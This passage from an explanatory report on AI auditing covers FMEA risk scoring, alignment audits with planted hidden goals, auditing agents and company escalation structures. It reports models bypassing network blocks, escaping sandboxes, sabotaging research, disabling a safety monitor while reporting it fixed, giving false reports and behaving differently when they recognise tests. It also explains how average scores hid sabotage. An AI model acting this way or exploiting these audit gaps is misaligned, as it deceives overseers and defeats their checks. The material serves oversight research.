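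In the reflection stage, the company uses the results to decide what to do. Company X could confidently go ahead with the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces, turning the automatic trigger off by default and asking customers for permission. It might delay or cancel the screening tool. The engineers will want to know how close to equal the error rates must be, but Raji and colleagues don't give a number. They note that safety engineers normally set a threshold below which a risk is tolerable, and suggest that ethical standards could develop in the same way.

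Raji and colleagues call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and consider the slowness useful when the stakes are high. They allow a lighter version but don't specify which systems need the full one. A team in a hurry will tend to decide that its own project needs only the lighter version, so someone outside the project should choose.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

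The list of possible failures comes from an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US government released it as a military procedure in 1949, according to the trade publication Quality Digest, and engineers have since used it on the space shuttle and in nuclear plants. When Raji and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no one who had applied FMEA to ethical risks in large AI products.

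The analysts list everything a system has to do and ask how each function could go wrong. They score the effect of each failure for severity, its cause for how often it occurs, and the existing controls for how hard the failure is to detect. Each score runs from 1 to 10. The product of the three is the risk priority number, which can run from 1 to 1,000:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

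A detection score of 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure. This scale is easy to reverse by mistake, and at least one published description of the method does so. Reversing it would give the lowest priority to the failures that are hardest to detect.

Suppose the company with the stray network requests is building an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to maintain the company's software. Part of its analysis might look like this.

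| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to erase the customer database and its backups. A permission check almost always catches this. | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The agent describes its code changes misleadingly, and reviewers lose time. | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| The agent sends internal code to an outside address through a channel that nobody monitors. | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

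The third failure belongs at the top of the list, where its detection score put it. The other two are in a strange order, because a company working down the list would fix the misleading descriptions before it looked again at what protects its customer database. That order would make sense only if losing the database were at most five times as bad as wasting some reviewers' time, since the remaining scores multiply to 20 (5 × 4) for the descriptions and 4 (2 × 2) for the database. The severity scores imply a ratio of 3.3, but they are ranks and don't measure how much worse one harm is than the other.

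The other two scores have a similar problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and a detection scale on which the chance of missing a failure runs from below 0.01% to above 20%. On ten-point scales with those ends, moving from the bottom to the top of both multiplies the priority number by 100, but it multiplies the chance of an undetected failure by at least a million.

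Car makers ran into this problem long ago. Quality Digest (2020) compares a defect scored 10 × 8 × 3 with one scored 3 × 8 × 10. Both come to 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second can only annoy one. The usual remedy was to require attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number. Under that rule, the agent team would address the threat to the database first.

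By 2008 a manual from AIAG, the Automotive Industry Action Group, advised against using the number as the main measure of risk. Bioprocess Online reports that AIAG and the German car makers' association dropped it in 2019. They replaced it with a table that assigns each failure a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

A severity threshold would help less with a frontier model, since many of the failures that worry its developers would score 9 or 10. The analysts would have to rank those failures by occurrence, the score with the least data behind it. A table of guessed frequencies can look precise, and a director may not realise that a 2 for occurrence means nobody has seen the failure yet.

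### What happened when people tried it

The most detailed published trial is *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), which examined a model the researchers had built to find hip fractures in X-rays. They modified the Raji framework, carried out an FMEA, compared results across types of patient and fracture, and had a radiologist review every error the model made on a test set of 400 images.

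The model was excellent by the usual measure, which is how often it gives a random X-ray with a hip fracture a higher score than a random one without. It did so 99.4% of the time, compared with 96.9% for five radiologists. It still reached 98.0% on images from Stanford, although its training data came from a hospital in Adelaide.

The wider evaluation found two obstacles to using the model safely. At Stanford, the cut-off score above which the model reports a fracture no longer gave the same balance of missed fractures and false alarms. The headline measure cannot show this because it ignores the cut-off and depends only on how the model ranks images. An ordinary test on another hospital's data revealed the problem, so finding it owed little to the audit framework. The model also made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which is the kind of weakness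 that comparing patient groups is meant to find.

The trial supports the testing part of the framework better than the rest. The model had one narrow task, and its developers audited their own work. The model was also already finished, so the trial could not test whether an audit during development would have changed a design choice.

Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapted the five stages for medicine in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). They see the failure analysis as useful for starting a critical discussion, but do not think it can establish whether a system is acceptable. They also warn that such analyses are incomplete and hard to reproduce, so a second team might produce a different list of possible failures. They divide each stage between developers, who can change the model, and users such as hospitals, who can only change how they use it.

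There is less evidence from technology companies. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people whose job was to assess the social and ethical risks of AI systems at six companies. Interviewees from four of the companies described formal ethics reviews. Where these were optional, teams adopted them unevenly. One research manager typically had a month to build a set of test cases, and another interviewee said some problems could take months or years to fix.

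The people who found a risk often could not do anything about it. One ethics analyst said that the team assessing a component might have no power to act on the result. A research scientist imagined a product team answering, "this is nice, but it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". There was a similar obstacle with the stray network requests, and better documents would not remove it. A later section covers how a company can tie audit results to its decisions and incentives.

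Most interviewees liked the structure that FMEA would give their work, but this is thin evidence because they had no background in safety engineering. Each heard a five-minute introduction that used a car tire as the example, then discussed the method for about ten minutes. Some doubted that FMEA would suit the companies they knew. One product manager said it was so far from the engineering culture that a company would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

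### What has to change for a general-purpose model

The photo booth has one purpose, and the smile detector changes only when somebody retrains it. Neither is true of a large language model. Interviewees told Rismani and colleagues that they did not see how FMEA would work for a system with either no defined application or a great many applications. One added that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries, so analysts cannot list its parts as they would for a tire.

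One response is to run several smaller analyses. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA to text-to-image models, with a separate analysis for each of three scopes along the development process. It warns that results can differ drastically with the scope. A language model developer could audit each product built on the model and, separately, start from a short list of unacceptable harms and ask how the model could contribute to them in any use. The product audits would miss uses that customers invent after release, and the harm-based audit would miss harms that are not on the list.

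A frontier developer would more naturally audit a project against its frontier safety framework than against principles such as "justice", which give little guidance on AI help with cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit "almost entirely absent" from these frameworks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for making its framework subject to independent internal audit. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% because it promised audits of compliance with its policy, which do not test whether the policy reduces the risk. Anthropic also scored 25%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

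Analysts cannot list every ability of a general-purpose model in advance, because developers discover some only after training. A failure analysis written at the proposal stage therefore covers only the failures people could imagine then. Raji and colleagues already wanted auditors to update the analysis with test results. For a large model, the team would have to reopen it whenever an evaluation, even of a partly trained version, revealed a new ability. An ability that raises one occurrence score may raise many others. If a model turns out to be good at finding software flaws, for example, every row that relies on a software barrier needs a new detection score.

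Updates cause a related problem, because new data can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Raji and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among machine-learning engineers, "Change Anything Change Everything". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises model cards and datasheets as snapshots. It proposes a shared, time-stamped record of changes and approvals across the life of a model, and offers a small software library that logs them during ordinary development work. An auditor can use such a record to tell which version an old conclusion covered and what has changed since. The record would show when a manager approved an update, but not whether the manager had read the test results. A sensible audit report would also name the changes that invalidate its conclusions, such as new training data or access to a new tool.

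The audit also has to happen earlier if the company's own staff use the model first. Raji and colleagues placed their audit before launch, when a product normally gets its first users. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that many organisations building frontier systems are likely to deploy them internally. An agent that maintains the company's software can do damage months before any customer sees it, so auditors have to reach their conclusions before the agent gets its first real permissions. Part of their evidence comes from tests of the trained model, which the next section covers.

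FMEA may also be the wrong tool for agents, or at least an insufficient one. In the case of the stray network requests, an analyst would have listed "the block on outside connections fails" and might have given it a 2 for difficulty of detection, since someone on shift was watching the logs. That person did detect the failure, but the vice president who could stop the run never heard about it.

Rismani and colleagues also asked their interviewees about a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which would have a better chance of exposing this gap. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, what commands each controller gives and what information it gets back. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, and how each of those failures could occur. In this case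 the command is "stop the run", the vice president gives it, and the only information coming back is a weekly summary by the research director. Diagramming this would show the danger before any model misbehaves. Interviewees expected STPA to need more training and more coordination between teams than FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before exploring it further.

Auditors of an agent need records of what it did. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, because its description of itself depends on its instructions and training as well as on what happened. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions by their own developer, therefore relies on runtime records to check whether the mechanisms meant to build an agent's memory had run at all. It notes that model cards and similar documents have no place for this information. An agent with broad access to a company's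 systems might alter such records, so the company should store them where the agent has no write access.

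## Examining a trained model before it is used or released

Once training ends, developers can experiment on the model and replace some of the guesses in a failure analysis with observations. In a model audit, capability tests measure what the model can do when asked, such as breaking into a server. An alignment audit examines what the model tends to do without being asked, such as misleading users, working around restrictions or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Tendencies are harder to test because a model may misbehave in one situation out of a thousand, and the auditors have to find it.

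### From a question to a cause

Suppose the company whose model sent requests out of a sealed test environment now wants its engineers to use that model. Whether the model is safe is too vague a question to test, so the audit team could ask instead what sets off the requests and whether the model mentions them when it reports on its work. The team should also write down in advance which answers would lead it to advise against internal use, so that the audit has a standard to check against.

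The team then needs the logs, the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A version with reduced safety training is also useful, because the finished model may refuse tasks it is able to do. Anthropic used such a version to measure how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a document in which the developer describes a new model and its tests.

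Auditors test behaviour by running the model on many tasks and changing one thing at a time. For example, if the model sends outside requests in 14 of 200 runs where a software package it needs is missing, and in none of 200 runs where the package is present, it is probably looking for the package. That is less alarming than an attempt to contact someone, but the model still bypassed a block to try to get the package.

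The team can look inside the model to check whether it registered the block as a restriction, which behaviour alone doesn't show. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to identify which patterns in those numbers correspond to which ideas. If a pattern linked to "forbidden" is active just before each request, ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain the requests. The team can also suppress the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes, which gives better evidence than timing alone.

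To find the cause, the auditors can test the checkpoints. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, they can halve the range with each test and find where it started among 64 checkpoints in six rounds. They then search the training data from that interval, where they might find programming exercises that gave full marks for a working program however the model obtained the missing package. Retraining without those exercises from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appeared would test the explanation, but it is expensive. A company in a hurry may just train the model not to send outside requests, which could leave the habit of getting around obstacles intact.

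The auditors should report the conditions, the rate, the likely cause and their confidence in it, and what they did not test. A vice president learns much more from "It happened in seven per cent of runs with a missing package, probably because of the exercises, and we did not test longer tasks" than from "moderate concern".

### A game with a planted fault

A company can count the faults its auditors find but not the ones they miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a game to measure what auditors miss. One group deliberately trains a fault into a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

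Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a software vendor's account of the experiment, calls the planted fault "reward model sycophancy". A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. The researchers trained their test model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly and to keep this goal secret, so auditors could not discover it simply by asking.

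Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving an AI auditor the same model that human research teams had earlier investigated in an auditing game. In one run, the auditor used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. This habit is harmless in itself, but to win the game the auditor had to work out the goal behind it.

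Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning instead of exact words were key to the AI auditor's successes. Both require access that outsiders who can only chat with the model don't have.

The game is a poor way to measure human auditors. A person can play only once before knowing the answer, auditors differ in skill, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Researchers can run an AI auditor as often as they like, because it can start each game without knowing the answer.

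### AI systems as auditors

Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested each on models with planted faults.

| Agent | Task | Success | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal, using conversation, training data and the model's internals | 13% of single attempts; 42% after combining many attempts | Fixes on early hypotheses |
| Evaluation builder | Write and run a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it | Fails mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours |
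| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of probing conversations with no set target | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | A person must review many transcripts that only look worrying |

The investigator's 42% is low given that Anthropic combined many attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently 13% of the time, four would include at least one success in 43% of cases. The attempts may have missed the same things, or the program that combined them may not have reliably picked the right answer from the proposals. Anthropic also used the hidden-goal game while developing the investigator, and acknowledges that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

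The evaluation builder did well, but its job was easier because a researcher had already told it what to look for. The red-teaming agent comes closest to a real audit. It found behaviour in a real model, including a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card, but its false alarms use up the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built a larger test set, AuditBench. Its 56 models have planted behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, that they do not disclose when asked. In these tests, the auditing agent did best with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs, although tools for reading its internals could help. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A detection rate from one set of planted faults may therefore not hold for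 another, let alone for a fault that arose by accident.

Anthropic's main tool for this work is Petri. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, one model plays the user and simulates the software around the target model, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic released Petri publicly in October 2025. By then it had already used agents of this kind for the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, and the UK AI Security Institute had tried an early version of Petri on Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for the target model to recognise that it is being tested. A later add-on, Dish, runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model would have in real use. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit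 Meridian Labs.

### Could the audit catch a saboteur?

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor other AI systems and help assess new models, so a model that sabotaged this work could make the next model less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's normal audit would detect such a model.

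Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own projects, and used two harmless versions for comparison. To make the training examples, they told a model to sabotage tasks, recorded what it did, and removed the instruction from the record. One of the three versions learned from examples of blatant sabotage, and the other two from examples in which the model had been told to be subtle, though some of these were still obvious. None of the three learned to hide from an audit.

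Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting situations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but Bowman is a very experienced auditor and the result may not hold for a typical one.

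In one transcript, a model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported the problem as fixed. In another, a model correctly refused an employee's demand to release an AI system without permission, and an auditor who scored only the refusal would have passed the model. However, its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and weighed whether the request was a test.

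Without Bowman, the automated audit would have caught only the blatant saboteur. It had flagged individual incriminating transcripts from the other two, but this evidence did not show up in its overall report or average scores. For example, if 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 10 on a ten-point scale instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.08. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

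The harmless models also behaved suspiciously. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman found no other clear examples and did not call it a saboteur, but a real audit would have followed up on the report. Both harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models on sale. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot among models as well behaved as those.

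The saboteurs were also easier to detect because they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, and each occasionally did something that could not pass for a mistake. If a model only did slightly worse work than it was capable of, no single transcript would incriminate it. Auditors would have to compare its average performance with what they expected of it, and the researchers had not seen their automated agents do this well. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that Anthropic's audit, with a skilled person reading transcripts, would probably catch a model that sabotaged its work openly.

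### The assessments of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

The alignment chapters of Anthropic's system cards combine several kinds of evidence. For one chapter, Anthropic drew on reports from staff who had tried the model, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data and the automated behavioural audit. A Claude model also reviewed the assessment.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026 with the best audit scores of any Claude model up to then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test across thousands of simulated scenarios and says the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but it conceded that its testing "still has limits".

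Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Both models are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the system card section by section. The alignment tests covered cheating during training, impossible tasks, honesty, bias in the model's own favour, publishing harmful software packages and the ability to evade safeguards. Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internals, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests.

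Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which is too small to be meaningful. The fall from 21% is far too large to be chance, but 3.1% is still more than 50 escapes, which matters for a model that will run many thousands of tasks inside the company.

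Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for both models. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees about Mythos 5.2, but he thinks such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes" because nobody has specified what result would change them.

The rating has changed once in 2026, in response to real incidents rather than an audit score. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the behavioural audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, then raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

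### Models that recognise a test

A model trained on large amounts of text about AI can often tell an artificial scenario from real work. If it behaves better when it detects a test, auditors learn little about how it behaves in real use. Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

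The company also checks whether a model recognizes that it is being tested without saying so. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally represented the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

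The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse. The audit makes the model look safer than it is if recognising a test made it more careful in those 43%, and less safe than it is if the model became careless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

Comparing models gives a hint about the sandbox results.

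| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts in which recognising a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 recognised tests about equally often, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox about one-sixth as often, so better detection of tests is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two columns come from different tests, and a model might find a deliberately weakened sandbox especially easy to recognise.

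A more direct check is to suppress the internal pattern that represents "this is a test" and repeat the audit. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Suppression raised deceptive behaviour more sharply in Opus 4.7 than in any earlier generation, a result Anthropic called moderately concerning. In some other models, though, less recognition of tests has accompanied less worrying behaviour, so auditors need to measure the effect for each new model.

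The alternative is to make the tests more realistic. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave the auditing agent instructions, tool descriptions and code from actual deployments. This raised the average "realism win rate" of its audits from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Either recognising a test had little effect on this kind of cheating, or the tests were still too artificial to reveal the effect.

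### Deadlines, access and judges from the same family

The system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks apart, and the one for Mythos 5.2 followed seven weeks later. Behaviour tests can run overnight, but tracing an odd result to its cause takes people and time. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the alignment assessment of Opus 4.7. The model's published comment said that the company had produced the assessment under time pressure, that some questions remained unanswered, and that the evidence about internal use was more limited than for earlier models.

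Outside testers have even less time. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. METR studied the model's effect on AI research and states in its summary that it does not assess the model's alignment. Readers could easily assume that METR had confirmed Anthropic's alignment scores, because Anthropic names METR as an outside evaluator just before describing them. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

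Auditors mostly test for faults that someone has imagined. Scenarios based on real incidents are valuable, but a company can write them only after the incident. Open-ended conversations with a red-teaming agent test a wider range of behaviour, but the agent starts from situations people describe and scores the results against a list of behaviours people chose.

The investigators and judges are often models from the same company as the model being examined, which raises a concern about favouritism. Anthropic has measured this by telling judge models that Claude wrote the transcript they were scoring. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a more noticeable bias for the older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also had both newer models audit Mythos Preview, and *Automated Behavioral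 Audit*, another summary of the card, reports that the trends were consistent between the two auditors.

This eases the concern about favouritism but not the concern about shared blind spots. Two models with similar training may both miss the same kind of deception, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Using judges from other developers would help, as would having people read more transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges part of the broader problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

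### How much a clean result is worth

A single confirmed transcript can prove that a model has a fault. A clean audit only makes a fault less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the audit would have found one. Let q be the probability of a serious hidden fault before the audit, and d the chance that the audit finds such a fault if it exists. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

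q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If the auditors start at q = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the audit would find the fault | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% (the model hides it in every test) | 10% |
| 13% (one attempt by Anthropic's investigator) | 8.8% |
| 42% (many attempts combined) | 6.1% |
| 70% (the red-teaming agent) | 3.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The detection rates in the middle rows come from planted faults, and researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. The rate for an unforeseen fault could be much lower, and nobody can measure it directly. Repeating the audit helps if it missed the fault by chance, but not if the model recognises every test or if no scenario involves the fault.

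Large numbers of transcripts can also mislead. By the same arithmetic as for a sample of alerts, 2,100 clean transcripts would make it unlikely that a model misbehaves in more than about 0.14% of tasks, but it could still misbehave in about 1,400 tasks out of a million. This limit also assumes that the transcripts are a random sample of real work, which audit scenarios are not.

A company can at least keep testing how often its auditors find the kinds of faults it knows how to plant. It could include a model with a planted fault in some of its real audits without telling the auditors, much as an internal auditor triggers a test alert to see who responds. If the auditors missed the planted fault, executives would know to give little weight to a report that found no faults in the real model audited alongside it.

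## How findings reach researchers, executives and the board

The audit team at the company with the stray network requests found that the model gets around the block on outside connections when a software package is missing, probably because some training exercises rewarded it for doing so. An engineer has to repair this and needs the detailed logs to do it. The directors have to judge whether the company is taking more risk than they agreed to, and a one-paragraph summary is more useful to them than the logs.

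### One finding in four forms

| Reader | What the reader has to do | The finding in a form that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Reproduce the fault and repair it | With the package missing, 14 of 200 runs send a request to an outside address. With it present, none of 200 do. Proposed fix: give no marks to programs that obtained the package from outside, and retrain from the last checkpoint before the behaviour began. |
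| Research lead | Rearrange the work | Retraining takes nine days and moves internal release from 3 to 12 March. Two other teams are waiting for the model. |
| Executive | Choose an option and take responsibility for the remaining risk | Decide by Friday. Option A: retrain. Option B: release now with the packages preinstalled. Option C: release unchanged. The audit team recommends A. Nobody has tested longer tasks, so some risk remains even then. |
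| Board | Judge whether management is staying within agreed limits | The board's limit rules out internal use of a model known to get around security restrictions. Management chose option B and considers it within the limit. The audit team disagrees. This is the second such disagreement this year. |

In this company, the auditor who ran the tests writes up the finding for the engineer. The research lead adds the schedule, because only someone who knows the plan can say how nine days would affect it. The head of safety turns both into a page of options, and the executive's office uses that page to write the board paper. The board therefore gets its account from the office whose decision it has to judge, unless the chief audit executive writes to it separately.

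Each writer cuts something, so "seven per cent of runs with a missing package" easily becomes "seven per cent of runs" and then "occasional network errors". The cause can be lost too, because the research lead can adjust the schedule knowing only how long the repair will take. An executive who never hears the cause may think that preinstalling the packages solves the problem, and so overrate Option B, although the model has probably learned to get around obstacles in general.

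The audit team's objection and the rejected options are the easiest things to leave out of a board paper, because management has already decided. If management reports each incident separately, as already resolved, directors may also not notice that an incident is the second in a year.

Directors cannot read 400 transcripts, so somebody has to summarize the finding, but a summary can hide as much as the average scores did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment. The easiest protection is to attach the original finding and let the auditor correct each later version before it goes to the next level. This works only if the auditor can object without permission from the person who wrote the summary.

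Executives also have to tell the person who raised a warning what they decided. An engineer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the executive considered the warning or never received it, and may not bother to report the next one.

### How many warnings arrive

Suppose a warning must pass from an engineer to a research lead, then to an executive, and then to the board. If each of these three handovers independently has an 80% chance of passing it on in usable form (an invented figure, for illustration), the chance that it reaches the board in usable form is 0.8³, or about 51%.

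If the company adds a second, independent route of the same quality, both routes fail with probability (1 − 0.512)², or about 24%, so the warning arrives about 76% of the time. The result changes if the routes share a handover or if the company shortens the first route instead of adding a second.

| Arrangement | Chance that the warning reaches the board |
|---|---|
| One route, three handovers | 51% |
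| Two routes that share the first and last handovers | 61% |
| One route, two handovers | 64% |
| Two routes that share the last handover | 70% |
| Two fully independent routes | 76% |
| One route, one handover | 80% |

A single handover works better than two independent routes with three handovers each. This is a reason to let the head of audit or safety speak to directors without going through an executive, although somebody still has to bring the finding to the head of audit or safety.

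Few companies have fully independent routes. A safety team and a research team may both depend on the same engineer to notice a log entry and on the same chief executive to pass their reports to the board. Staff on both routes may own shares whose value depends on the next release. People also relax when they know a second route exists. A research lead who hears that "safety is already looking at it" may drop the matter, while the safety team assumes the research lead has told the executive.

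Two routes can also fail together because of a warning's content. Suppose half of all warnings are easy to act on, and each person passes these on with probability 0.95. Acting on the other half would delay a release, and each person passes these on with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but one route delivers 86% of the easy warnings and only 27% of those that would delay a release. Adding a second route with the same probabilities raises the latter figure to 47%. A company could look at its overall figures, conclude that reporting works, and still miss more than half of the warnings that would delay a release.

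Nobody has published a measured handover rate for an AI company. A company could estimate its own by checking how many of last year's serious findings appear in recognisable form in the board papers. Gomez and colleagues list safety committees, escalation and override controls among the subjects of a governance-level audit, so this check would be ordinary work for internal auditors. The check would still miss spoken warnings that nobody wrote down.

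### OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee

OpenAI's staff compile the results of capability tests into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes it as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It can recommend approving a release, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections.

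OpenAI's leadership then decides what to do, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's participation. This exception weakens the group's scrutiny when it would be most useful, because an executive in a hurry has the strongest reason to skip a sceptical committee. The group's members are also managers in the company they advise, so they lack an internal auditor's independence.

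The last stage at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) states that the committee was formed in May 2024 and oversees major model releases. The committee can see the process, review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These are strong powers, but requiring reports helps only if the directors know there is something to ask about.

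OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code of Practice. It said that its existing Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Under the new framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and records the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

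Those written conditions could make a later finding much harder to dismiss. If the justification for a model assumes that the model will not get past network restrictions, the 14 runs contradict that assumption, and anyone who reads both the justification and the finding can see that the company needs to reconsider. Without the written conditions, the audit team would have to persuade each reader that the finding matters.

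It is less clear from outside how incidents reach executives and the board. Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, OpenAI collects possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff then assess how severe each one is and notify the appropriate internal teams. The public framework doesn't state how severe an incident must be before an executive or a director must be told. The risk assessment rules also apply mainly to released models, and cover internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

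OpenAI sends material changes to its governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code. That board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI mentions ongoing legal and compliance reviews as a way to check that staff follow the framework. These reviews are second-line work in the three lines model.

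OpenAI can escalate a result quickly when it matches a threshold set in advance. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra, based on expert assessments and evaluations "over the past few days". The Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release, so the conclusion immediately affected research.

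This is the company's own account, and it describes the easiest kind of finding to pass on, because the evaluators were testing a defined capability against a named threshold and a group was expecting their results. If a model looks for missing packages outside its sandbox, that behavior may not match any threshold. Someone then has to argue that it deserves an executive's attention, and the finding can be dropped each time it is passed on.

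OpenAI said on 18 August, weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also adding monitoring throughout development and introducing safeguards earlier. No rewritten version is publicly known, so it is unclear whether leadership will keep the right to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, or whether some findings will have to go straight to the board committee.

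### Anthropic: a named officer and Risk Reports

Anthropic gives one person responsibility for its safety framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, found no other company with such a detailed description of an executive risk officer.

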